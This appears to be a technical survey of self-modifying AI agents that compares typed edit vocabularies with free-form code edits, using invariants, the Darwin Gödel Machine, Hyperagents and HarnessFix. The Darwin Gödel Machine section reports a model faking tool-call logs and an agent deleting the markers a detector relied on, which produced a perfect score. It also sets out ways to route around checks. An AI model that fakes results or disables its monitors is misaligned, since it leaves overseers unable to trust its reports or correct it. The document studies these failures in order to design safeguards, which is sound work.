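# Typed edit vocabularies for AI systems that modify themselves, compared with free-form changes

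## What a typed edit is and why it might be safer

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to the instructions, tools, code or weights that shape its later behaviour. Most current examples are agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment service and reading the results. The model depends on surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, to assemble the text it reads, carry out the actions it requests, store information between steps and decide when the work stops. The harness includes prompts, tools, memory, control code, checks and permissions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, classifies methods by whether an update changes the model's parameters or the parts around the model. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) give practical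 reasons for changing the harness: it avoids retraining and works even when the operator has no access to the weights.

A typed edit is a named operation with declared fields, such as "set the retry limit to 3", which a program can check before applying it. A free-form edit is arbitrary code or text, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that can rewrite its own code. The model that proposes either kind of edit is called the editor, and it may be the agent's own model or a separate one. The full list of typed edits an editor can make is its edit vocabulary. Engineers can reason about this list before the system runs, which they cannot do for arbitrary code. However, the list may lack the edit needed to repair a particular failure.

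### The self-modification loop

Wei and colleagues describe self-modification as a rule for getting from one harness to the next. The current harness runs a batch of tasks, an assessor scores the runs, and an update procedure returns either a revised harness or the old one. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the work that follows a run into four stages: diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying the ones that pass.

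In an invented example, an online shop's refund agent reads a customer's request, looks up the order, consults the refund policy and calls a payment service. The agent works through 200 tickets, and for each one the harness records the text the model read, the tools it called and the replies it got. On eleven tickets the payment service timed out and the customer received nothing. The editor reads those records and writes a diagnosis, which states what caused the failure and in which part of the system, called the failure layer. Here the editor attributes the failure to control flow, because the harness stopped after a single call, and proposes raising the retry limit from 0 to 3. An acceptance check runs the changed agent on a set of tickets, and software then either keeps the edit or discards it and leaves the old harness in place. A regression is a ticket that the agent handled correctly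 before the edit but fails after it. A kept edit affects every later run, including the runs whose failures the editor will read next.

Diagnosis is the least reliable step. Researchers don't even agree on how many layers to distinguish. Shah and Kathrotia use four harness components, while *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026), which presents the repair system HarnessFix, uses seven layers. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) separates diagnosis from repair, meaning a change from failure to success on the task. An editor can name a cause and then write a revision that fixes nothing. A diagnosis can also be too broad. *Ecdysis* (2026), a study of how harnesses learn from failures, describes a real refund case on a retail benchmark in which a self-edit responded to one local model error by adding a global restriction.

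Under Wei and colleagues' definition, an edit may revise checks inside the harness but not the final assessment or the records behind it. Otherwise the editor could raise the score by changing how it is calculated.

### What a restriction can limit

Restrictions on the editor differ in what they hold fixed, and a system can be strict in one respect and wide open in another.

Some typed edit vocabularies limit which parts of a system an edit can change. In *PACE*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system at Amazon in which small language models revise their own prompts and problem-solving code. Software blocks any attempt to edit or delete the two functions that the code uses to call the language model, and raises an error.

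Others limit which operations an edit can perform. In *MANTA* (2026), a planner repairs a team of agents by changing how they connect. For most tasks, a repair consists of at most three operators from a short list, such as adding or removing a communication link. Deterministic code discards unrecognised operators and rejects the whole proposal if the resulting team breaks a structural rule.

Software can also check the contents of an edit's fields. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a related problem, in which several agents share a record of a task's state and none modifies itself. An agent may change the record only through a patch that names a path, an operation and a value. Software checks that the agent's role may write to that path and that the value has the type declared for that path. Deletion is off by default.

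Finally, a restriction can tie the permitted edits to the diagnosis, so that a failure blamed on memory allows only memory edits. HarnessFix chooses its repair operators by failure layer in this way. This sharply narrows the editor's choice, but it also makes a wrong diagnosis more harmful. If the refund agent's editor wrongly blames the timeouts on the wording of the prompt, it can't change the retry limit. PACE is less strict. It uses a summary of recent errors to guide the next code proposal without restricting it, and a numerical gate blocks all code edits until prompt edits have stopped helping.

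PACE also shows that a reviewer can learn almost nothing about a change from a typed label alone, such as "modify the solver function". Every code edit in PACE is a typed call that names a module and a target and specifies whether to modify, add or delete. But the call also has a field for new code that takes arbitrary Python, provided the resulting function keeps the agreed inputs and outputs. Eight of the ten categories of edit that Ling and colleagues list are free-form in this sense.

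These limits offer little protection if they exist only as requests in the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia point out that plain-text safety rules are not enforced unless code blocks the disallowed call. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this point. If a program can rewrite all of its own source, some sequence of changes rewrites any safety rule stored there, and the evaluator that guards the rule can be rewritten too. Unconditional protection needs a boundary outside the program's write access. Strictly speaking, a restriction is enforced only if software applies it regardless of what the editor writes, and the editor cannot change that software.

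### Four claims in favour of typed edits

The safety case for a typed edit vocabulary rests on four claims: it shrinks the set of systems that the loop can reach, makes each change easier for people to review, lets them trace a change in behaviour to the edit that caused it, and lets them undo that edit cleanly. The claims can be assessed separately, and some have better evidence than others.

The size of the reachable set matters because a test of one version covers only that version. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that the property worth securing in a self-modifying agent, which for them is the capacity to keep learning from human correction, must survive "any sequence of permissible self-modifications". An edit vocabulary gives the word "permissible" a definite meaning. For the invented refund agent, suppose that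 typed edits can change four settings and nothing else:

| Setting | Permitted values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Retry limit for the payment call | 0 to 5 | 6 |
| Order in which the agent consults order database, refund policy and fraud screen | any order | 6 |
| Preconditions that a ticket must meet before any payment | any subset of ten | 1,024 |
| Verification of payments | on or off | 2 |

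The agent then has 6 × 6 × 1,024 × 2 = 73,728 possible configurations, regardless of the number or order of edits. Checking them all at one second each takes less than a day. These checks can answer any question that depends only on the settings, but they can't establish how the language model will treat an unusual ticket under a given configuration, because the model's behaviour varies from run to run and no test set contains every ticket.

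A single free-text field makes it impractical to list every possibility. If a fifth edit can attach a note of up to 200 characters to the agent's instructions, ordinary keyboard characters alone allow more than 10^395 different notes. Even the edits that Ling and colleagues class as template-constrained include prompt fields that hold prose about the agent's role and requirements. Few useful vocabularies will be as closed as the refund agent's. When a vocabulary has open fields, the first claim applies only to the part of the system that those fields cannot influence.

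The best numbers on review come from configuration files rather than self-modification. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) compares ways of making a known, correct change to files that control cloud software. In one, the change is a typed record (which resource, which field, what new value), and ordinary code replaces only the characters that need to change. In the others, a language model rewrites the whole file or writes out the differences. The typed method was right in all 415 runs, and each edit altered one line. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 405 runs when it rewrote the whole file. A smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right in 2.4% of runs and changed 921 lines on average.

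This result has limits, because nearly all of the 83 tasks edit a single file, and the typed method scores perfectly by design, since no model takes part in the editing step. With a strong model, the gap in accuracy is also only ten runs. The typed method still produces a one-line change that a person can read in seconds, and it is more consistent. On six tasks, Sonnet's rewrite was correct on some attempts and corrupt on others. Davineni leaves the human reviewer to decide whether the change is a good idea, so the experiment measures faithful editing, not task success or safety. A reviewer could easily read a one-line edit that switches off the refund agent's verification and still misjudge it.

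Small typed edits make it easy to change one component at a time, which helps testers identify what each change did. *AgentAssay* (2026), on regression testing for agents, recommends this practice so that a regression can be traced to the component that changed. Shah and Kathrotia observe that rewriting a whole harness at once makes it hard to tell which change did what. But the effects of separate edits don't necessarily add up. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took eight agents that had evolved through many edits and installed two groups of those edits separately in the original agent. In six of the eight, the full set of changes gave higher average task success than either group alone. In the other two, one group by itself did better than the full set. In one of the coding cases, neither group helped until both were present. An edit's measured effect therefore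 applies to the harness it was tested in, and the next edit may change it. This evidence covers only task success.

Typed edits have an advantage in rollback because an operation with declared fields often has an obvious inverse. Ling and colleagues say their prompt-field edits take little effort to revert, and *ANNEAL* (2026) stores each accepted edit with instructions for reversing it and a pointer to the failure that prompted it. Restoring the software doesn't undo everything the system did, however. If the refund agent has paid some customers twice, resetting the retry limit to 0 does not recover the money. Wei and colleagues ask for separate safeguards on consequential actions because software recovery can address only a limited class of consequences.

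### The invariant argument

Engineers who verify programs and network protocols have a standard way of proving something about every state a system can reach without listing the states. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) states it as three conditions on a set of states I:

1. Every starting state is in I.
2. Every permitted step from a state in I leads to a state in I.
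3. Every state in I is safe.

If all three conditions hold, every reachable state is safe. The proof is by induction on the number of edits. After zero edits, the system is in I by the first condition. If it is in I after n edits, it is still in I after n + 1 by the second condition. The result therefore covers edit sequences of any length and order, without testing each one. The set I, or the property that defines it, is called an inductive invariant.

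Suppose the shop in the refund agent example must never pay twice for one order. A double payment can happen when a payment goes through but the confirmation arrives after the harness has stopped waiting. The harness may then call the service again, and it reads the payment ledger first only if verification is on. A double payment therefore requires a retry limit above 0 and verification off, so the natural invariant is "the retry limit is 0 or verification is on". Of the 73,728 configurations, 43,008 satisfy it and 30,720 do not.

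The shop starts with a retry limit of 0 and verification on. Raising the limit to 3 is harmless because the ledger check prevents a repeat payment. Turning verification off instead is also harmless because, without retries, there is never a second call. With both edits, a late confirmation can lead to four payments. An acceptance check that compares each edit with the original harness passes both. A check that tests the second edit on top of the first also passes it, unless the test tickets happen to include a late confirmation. Checking edits one at a time, with no invariant behind the check, guarantees nothing about the result of a sequence of edits.

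The vocabulary fails the second of the three conditions. The configuration with three retries and verification on satisfies the property, but one permitted edit turns it into a configuration that does not. Verification researchers call this a counterexample to induction, and *CIll* (2026) uses such counterexamples to guide language models towards better invariants. An engineer can fix the problem by attaching conditions to the operations, so that an edit may switch verification off only while the retry limit is 0 and may raise the limit only while verification is on. Every permitted edit then preserves the property, and no sequence of them can reach any of the 30,720 bad configurations.

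There are two ways to meet the second condition. One is to design the operations so that they cannot break the property. *Hazelnut* (2016) did this for a program editor in which the programmer changes code only through defined edit actions, and a machine-checked proof shows that the program is well-typed after every action. The other is to let the editor propose any edit in the vocabulary and test each result. PatchBoard applies a patch to a temporary copy of the shared record, checks the copy against the declared structure and any registered invariants, and commits the patch only if everything passes. Both methods preserve the property over edit sequences of any length, but they cover only properties that someone has stated and a program can decide. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a record with a valid structure in their system may still contain false statements.

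Real systems need several such rules at once, and the rules can depend on each other. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) notes that a system's steps need not preserve each supporting rule on its own, as long as they preserve all the rules and the safety property together. A reviewer who checks an edit against one rule at a time may miss this dependence. Finding a suitable set of rules is also hard in general. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* reports that, for most interesting classes of system, no algorithm can decide whether an adequate invariant exists. The refund agent avoids this difficulty because it has a finite number of configurations, and a program can visit them all.

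Adding the free-text note breaks the third condition, that satisfying the invariant implies safety. The second condition still holds, since a note cannot alter the retry limit or the verification switch. But suppose the note reads "if a payment times out, open a new ticket for the same order". The new ticket brings a second payment call, and the customer gets paid twice although the invariant holds throughout. A typed vocabulary with one open field can thus keep its formal guarantee even when that guarantee no longer ensures the safety its designers intended.

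### When edits pass alone and fail together

The refund agent's double payment is a contrived example of a general problem. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it when they combine their capabilities. The construction needs only three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others.

The most direct evidence of how often this happens with real edits comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They took updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools that four existing self-improvement methods had produced, with no attacker involved. For each pair of updates, they ran the original harness, each update alone and both together. A pair was eligible only if the original harness and each update alone ran safely, and each update preserved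 the agent's usefulness. Their example works like the refund case. One update adds a person named Bob to an authorised group, another stores a bank account that the group may use, and Bob can get at the account only when both are in place.

In the banking environment of AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents that use tools, 22 of 157 eligible pairs of updates (14%) were unsafe together. The counts were 2 of 11 on another benchmark and 19 of 1,243 on a third, so the rate depends heavily on the tasks and on how the researchers formed the pairs. They also found 18 sets of three updates in which each update and each pair was safe but the full set was not. Such measurements of safety are unusual in this literature. The updates were not typed edits from a closed list, so the result is evidence against checking changes one at a time but doesn't show how much a good vocabulary would help. Checking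 every combination soon becomes impractical. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, three kinds of component with ten stored states each yield 1,300 combinations across components, and with a hundred states each they yield over a million.

Task performance shows the same weakness. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let agents write new rules for themselves and replayed earlier sessions before making a rule permanent. Of 383 rules that the replay test rejected, 211 had improved on the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. A check of only the original failure would have kept all 211. Wang and colleagues, in *Beneath the Surface*, found that each of the sixteen evolved agents they examined solved some tasks that the original agent never had and failed others that the original had solved.

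Small tolerances also add up. Most acceptance checks allow a slight loss because scores are noisy, and Wei and colleagues show that the total loss is only guaranteed not to exceed the sum of these allowances. With a tolerance of 0.05 per edit on a scale from 0 to 1, that limit covers the whole scale after twenty accepted edits, so it no longer guarantees anything. Tayebati and colleagues use this tolerance and guard against the build-up by replaying their whole collection of past cases under all the active rules at once.

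Re-testing the accumulated system is useful, but it protects only what the tests measure. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that checking edits for regressions does not by itself establish that consent requirements, permissions and other safety attributes still hold. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes a partial remedy: writing the safety properties as machine-checkable invariants and checking them again at every release.

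Where nobody can state an invariant, statistical tests are a weaker substitute. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) sets an overall limit on the probability of wrongly accepting an edit and assigns each new proposal a smaller share of that limit, so the total stays bounded however long the loop runs. The method may refuse edits indefinitely when the evidence is weak. It also bounds only errors about measured improvement, so a refund agent that pays twice when a confirmation arrives late could pass every test if late confirmations are rare.

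## Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent free to rewrite its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent change any line of its own Python code, with no edit vocabulary. Benchmark scores largely determine which versions produce new ones. The system's record shows what free-form editing can achieve and how it can go wrong, so it is a useful standard for judging the restrictions in later sections.

### From proof to benchmark scores

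The name comes from a theoretical design in Schmidhuber (2003), *Gödel Machines*, for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which puts a number on success. It then searches for a proof that switching to a candidate program now has higher expected utility than keeping the current one. The value of keeping the current program includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so switching now must also be better than waiting. The rewrites are free-form, but the program can change a proof only through six instructions, none of which can insert a false theorem. A proof gives a much stronger guarantee than any test result, but it covers only what the utility function measures, and the machine must ignore every improvement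 that it cannot prove.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with experiments, because in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system will help. An extra testing tool, for example, may be useful in one set-up and confuse the agent in another. Their first agent combined a language model, whose weights never change, with two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other viewed files or overwrote them whole. Each round then has five steps:

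1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed and the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software project.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child agent.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt a larger set.
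5. Software adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

For an agent with benchmark score α (from 0 to 1) and n working children, the chance of selection in step 1 is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 that a childless agent gets for solving a fifth of its tasks. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, so the search is about equally likely to pick either agent.

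Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the acceptance check in step 5 loose. A child can pass without scoring higher than its parent, so regressions can enter the archive. Two ancestors of their best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, scored below their own parents. A check that rejected every lower-scoring child would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

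The agent cannot change the model's weights, the archive, the selection formula or the diagnosis step, because they all lie outside the code it can edit.

### Results from 2025

After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. At the time, the best human-designed, open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the self-modifying agent's success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These figures are mainly of historical interest because newer models have long since overtaken the ones used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

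Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The Polyglot figures here come from a 50-task subset, where the full system scored higher than on the whole benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

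The archive made the largest difference to task success, which all these figures measure. Without it, the Polyglot score never rose above its starting point. Every version in the table edits code freely, so the comparison does not show whether a typed vocabulary would have done better or worse.

Free-form self-edits often broke the agent. Only 51.3% of the agents that the full system generated on SWE-bench could still edit code, and the rest were useless for further work. A vocabulary whose operations always leave a working program would avoid many of these failures.

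A typed edit vocabulary might also have ruled out the most productive edit. The original file tool could only overwrite a whole file. One early descendant replaced it with a tool that swaps one exact piece of text for another and makes no change if the old text is missing or appears more than once. Many of the later improvements build on that agent. Another descendant used line-by-line edits and a rule that rejects a result too unlike the original. A typed label such as "improve the file editor" would fit both, although Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of one feature could perform very differently. The successful version is itself a narrow, checked editing operation, and the search found it without anyone imposing it.

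### Faked logs and missing markers

The language model behind the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes reported tool calls that had never happened. When its input contained a very long history of earlier calls, it could write a command and its supposed result as ordinary text. In one case it produced a log of six database tests, all passing in 0.001 seconds, and explained what each had verified, although no test had run. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, the fake log became part of the model's input, and the agent continued as if its code had passed.

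Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix this fault. In a separate run of 150 rounds, they scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned one point if its log contained no faked calls, and a second if it also used tools every time it called the model.

To detect faked tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. If those markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when the functions were visible.

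One line of agents reached 1.67 without gaming the score. It first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several fixes, such as removing text about calls that never happened. Another line reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but the agent could still fake tool calls. Its last edit had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the checker could not detect the fake calls.

The edit looked like routine tidying, and that may have been its whole purpose. It replaced the markers with a record of each tool's name, input and result, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". Sakana AI describes the change as sabotage of the detector, but the editor could not see the checking functions, and the published code doesn't establish a motive. The search favours high-scoring agents as parents, so it rewards an edit that disables a detector whether or not the effect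 was intended.

People caught the change because they could read every agent's edits in the archive. They had also designed the markers and knew what a missing marker meant. A reviewer without that knowledge could easily have approved the edit. This is evidence about safety rather than task success, but one case from one run can't show how often such edits occur.

### Which restrictions would have blocked the edit

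The checker was out of the agent's reach, but it relied on markers written by code in the agent's main file, among lines the agent had good reason to change. Restricting where the agent could make edits would have blocked this one. Engineers could put the code that runs tools and logs the calls outside the agent's write access, so that software rejects any change to it. PACE protects its two model-calling functions in a similar way. Wei and colleagues' definition of self-modification supports the same boundary, since it puts the records behind the final assessment off limits.

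Protecting only the markers would not be enough, because an agent could earn the same perfect score by filtering the model's text before the checker reads it. The boundary therefore has to enclose everything between the tool call and the score. One remedy from the line that scored 1.67 was to strip faked calls from the text. This is a real improvement if it keeps false results out of the agent's later input, but it is concealment if it only removes the faked calls from what the checker reads.

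Limiting the type of operation would not have helped, because the edit changed the body of an existing function, and a vocabulary for improving code almost has to allow that. A ban on deletion would probably have missed it too, because new log entries replaced the old ones. Tying the permitted edits to the diagnosis would not have helped either. The fault lay in how the agent handled tools, so a correct diagnosis would have allowed edits to the code that held the markers.

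A check on contents could have worked if the log had a declared structure that required the marker, because software would then have rejected the new format. A vocabulary limited to settings, such as the refund agent's retry limit, could not have changed the logging code, but it could not have produced the text-replacement tool either. The researchers' only restriction on the markers was an instruction in the prompt, and the edit violated it.

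Zhang and colleagues also mention having a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. A later section covers MOSS, Ouroboros and the Infinity Machine, which combine free code edits with broadly similar protected boundaries.

### What free-form editors do with their freedom

An agent that may write any code doesn't necessarily write a wide variety of it. The best available count concerns the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that keeps free-form editing but chooses parents differently. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44 for the two earlier methods they examined, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their method instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, which they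 call a clade:

estimated value = tests passed by the clade / tests attempted by the clade

Suppose one agent passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 30 of 100, while a second passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 60 of 100. The first agent scores higher, but its clade passes 35% of tests and the second agent's clade passes 57%, so the search favours the second. With this estimate, the correlation rose to 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The best agent solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench tasks in the experiment, compared with at most 53.33% for the earlier methods, and the search used less computing time.

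This finding is about task success, but it also matters for acceptance checks, because a good result after one edit is only weak evidence about the agent's later edits.

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine to compare it with their own security-testing agent, and sorted the variants it produced. Ten of the 69 variants contained no change. Of the other 59, 50 changed files in the agent's tools folder, and Fan and colleagues describe the typical change as a tool wrapper, a small piece of code around an existing tool. The changes were thus concentrated in the tool layer, although the agent could also have rewritten its planning, memory or control flow.

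The count comes from a single domain, and Fan and colleagues had an interest in showing that unstructured editing gets stuck, because they were presenting a rival method that divides the agent into four layers and considers edits to each in turn. A change to a file in the tools folder can also be more than a wrapper. Still, the pattern fits the Darwin Gödel Machine's most fruitful edit, which was to a tool. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, tools are also the main target of Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own harness while it works on a task.

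If the pattern holds more widely, a vocabulary with good operations for adding and changing tools would cover much of what free-form editors do. But the safety gain would be small if an "add tool" operation accepted arbitrary code, as PACE's code edits do. The count covers the edits that the editor proposed, not which ones worked, so we can't conclude from it that changes to the neglected layers would have helped little.

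Free-form edits also tend to do several things at once. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) sorts edits from systems that evolve programs into nine categories, such as efficiency, hyperparameter tuning (adjusting numerical settings) and architectural change. It found that 32.4% of the edits fit a single category and 52.4% fit exactly two. One edit, for example, adds a search operator and adjusts several constants. The programs in that study solve separate problems and don't modify the system that edits them, so the figures may not carry over to self-modifying agents. If they do, a vocabulary that allows one operation per edit would have to split most free-form changes into parts, and an acceptance check might reject a part that helps only alongside another.

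These counts don't show why an editor chose a particular change. Researchers have since re-analysed the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs to test whether the diagnosis influences the edit, and a later section covers their results.

### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failure into a proposal, and the agent could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent's instruction is little more than "Modify any part of the codebase". Parent selection and evaluation stay fixed in the main experiments.

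On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, although nobody had tailored them to coding. They also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, with a median accuracy of 71% on unseen papers. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand for this task reached 59%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one.

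Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvement procedure itself had got better. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze the meta agent, and had them build graders for Olympiad mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the median accuracy of the best graders was 63%, compared with zero for the original meta agent. Moving only the evolved meta agent to the new task gave a gain of 62 percentage points, and moving only the evolved task agent gave 10. Here too the initial graders failed on format, but the evolved meta agents were clearly better at getting past this and improving further. Among other things, they had written themselves a memory of past attempts and a tracker that compared scores across versions.

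In a further experiment, the researchers let hyperagents also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Hyperagents that started with random choice and could edit the rule had an average score of 0.491 across two domains, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the fixed, human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so this small test of task success showed no measurable benefit from making the rule editable.

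The safety measures restrict the environment around the edits but not what the edits contain. The agents' code runs in isolated containers with a restricted workspace, no general network access, and limits on time, memory and computation. The agents never see the final test tasks. The researchers log every prompt, tool call, code change and result, publish the logs, and have people oversee the experiments. They also say that keeping parent selection and evaluation fixed makes the experiments safer and more stable.

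These measures deal with different dangers. A container limits the damage bad code can do during an experiment, but it would not have stopped the agent from removing the markers, since the agent did this entirely within code it was allowed to edit. Logging lets people find such a change afterwards, provided they can read the edits as fast as the system makes them. Hidden test tasks can expose an agent that has merely learned to exploit its training tasks, but only if the final score doesn't depend on evidence the agent can alter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the tests doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score.

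Hyperagents also add a new source of error, because the memory and score tracker that guide later edits are part of the program, and any later version can rewrite them. The official scores come from outside the program, but a mistaken entry in the memory or tracker could still misdirect many rounds of editing, even while the evaluation remained sound. Zhang and colleagues expect that self-improving systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them, which may make safeguards like theirs infeasible.

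## HarnessFix: repair operators chosen by the layer that failed

HarnessFix takes nearly the opposite approach from hyperagents. Its editor must first decide which layer of the harness caused a failure, and can then choose only from the repairs allowed for that layer. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, which presents the system, argues that free access to core runtime code would cause unstable edits, broken architecture and widespread regressions. The researchers tested this by replacing their restricted repair step with free-form editing and comparing how many tasks the repaired agents completed.

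### The layers and their operators

The seven layers come from *Agent Harness Engineering*, a 2026 survey that argues that reliable task execution depends less on the model than on the software around it. HarnessFix has about forty repair operators, divided among the layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Two of its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Execution environment | The isolated space in which the agent's actions run | Tighten the sandbox; save and restore the environment |
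| Tool interface | How the agent finds, chooses and calls tools | Validate arguments; separate reading tools from writing tools |
| Context and memory | What the model sees at each step | Restate the task's constraints; isolate long-term memory |
| Lifecycle and orchestration | Control flow, retries and stopping | Bound retries and timeouts; guard against loops |
| Observability | Logs, errors and costs | Log errors and state changes; log what the model saw |
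| Verification and evaluation | Checks before, during and after the work | Require evidence of an effect before completion; compare expected and actual state |
| Governance and security | Permissions, approvals and audit trails | Require approval for high-impact actions; block out-of-scope actions |

HarnessFix derives its operators from the change histories of popular agent repositories, so they reflect how developers repair real harnesses. The list has gaps, however. For example, it has no operator for adding a new tool, although a new file-editing tool was the Darwin Gödel Machine's most productive edit.

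Most of the operators add or tighten something, and none has the stated purpose of removing a check or widening a permission. If the invented refund agent's editor correctly blames the timeouts on control flow, it gets the lifecycle operators, which include one for bounding retries and timeouts that covers the retry limit, but none for switching off verification. This tilt towards caution could make the vocabulary safer, but only if the code written under an operator does what the operator's name suggests.

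### From a missing payment request to a patch

The main worked example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The agent had to split the cost of a user's last three Amazon orders with three roommates and send each roommate a request through Venmo, a payment app. It found the roommates and the orders and read Venmo's documentation, which lists the recipient's email address as required, but it left the address out of its requests. The calls failed, but the model's code caught the errors without passing them on, so the environment reported success. The agent marked the task complete, and the harness accepted this although no payment request existed.

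HarnessFix uses four language-model agents to get from such a run to an accepted patch. The first converts the log into a sequence of steps. Each step records the message sent, the message received, the step's purpose, whether it succeeded and what it changed outside the agent. The same agent then adds links between the steps:

- Temporal links give the order of events.
- Provenance links connect a request to the earlier text from which the harness built it.
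- Control-flow links explain why the harness moved from one step to the next, for example to retry or to finish.

Provenance and control-flow links can also include the files and line numbers of the harness code responsible. An editor needs these references to trace the behaviour recorded in a log to the code or prompts that need changing.

The diagnosis agent starts from the benchmark's result, which here was that the run created no payment requests when it should have created three. It follows the links backwards and collects every step that might have contributed. It examines the evidence around each one, decides which steps were responsible and maps them to layers. The incomplete requests point to the tool interface, the hidden errors to observability, and the accepted completion to both lifecycle and verification. One failure can involve four layers, so a rule that allowed edits to only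 one of them could block part of the repair.

Because a single failure may be an accident, the diagnosis agent merges records from different tasks when they share a layer and a root cause. In this example, the merged flaw is that the harness accepts a task as complete even when no relevant state has changed. A repair agent then picks one primary operator, which requires evidence of an effect before the harness accepts completion. It adds two supporting operators from other layers, one to validate arguments and one to log errors and state changes.

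The repair agent turns these operators into a repair specification for the patch.

| Part of the specification | What it fixes | In the AppWorld example |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | The flaw, its layers, the operators and typical failures | Completion accepted with no relevant effect |
| Edit constraints | What the patch may and may not change | Open: completion and logging code. Forbidden: benchmark data, evaluator, task definitions, held-out tasks |
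| Required behaviour | What the harness must do afterwards | Expose API errors, and refuse to complete an action task until a relevant database change has occurred |
| Validation and risk | When to accept the patch | The flaw becomes rarer, with few regressions |

The patch corrects the harness, so the model may still leave out the email address, but it will now see the error and can try again. This is more general than a line in the prompt about email addresses. However, the patch also needs ordinary code to determine which tasks call for an action and which database changes are relevant. If that code is wrong, it will block an agent that was right to change nothing. The self-edit in *Ecdysis* made this kind of mistake when it answered one local error with a global restriction.

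### Free code inside a typed request

A HarnessFix repair is only partly typed. It names an operator and declares which files it may touch and what it must achieve, but the patch to those files is free-form code. As with PACE's code edits, which have the same structure, nobody can list the harnesses that HarnessFix might produce or prove an invariant about them from the operators alone.

The restriction is also only partly enforced by ordinary software, which runs the syntax and static checks. A language-model validation agent decides whether a patch stays within its scope and carries out the required repair. Simple code could enforce the list of permitted files, but it could not decide whether a patch is an instance of "loop guarding".

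A patch that passes these checks goes to a set of validation tasks, where it must meet two conditions:

fall in the target flaw's rate ≥ δ_min

number of newly failing tasks ≤ r_max

The system's operator sets both thresholds. Neither condition requires the agent to complete more tasks. To measure the flaw's rate, HarnessFix diagnoses the new failures and counts those with the same layer and root cause as before. A task that now fails for a different reason therefore counts as progress. This is reasonable when several flaws block the same task, but acceptance then depends on the same diagnostic method that prompted the edit.

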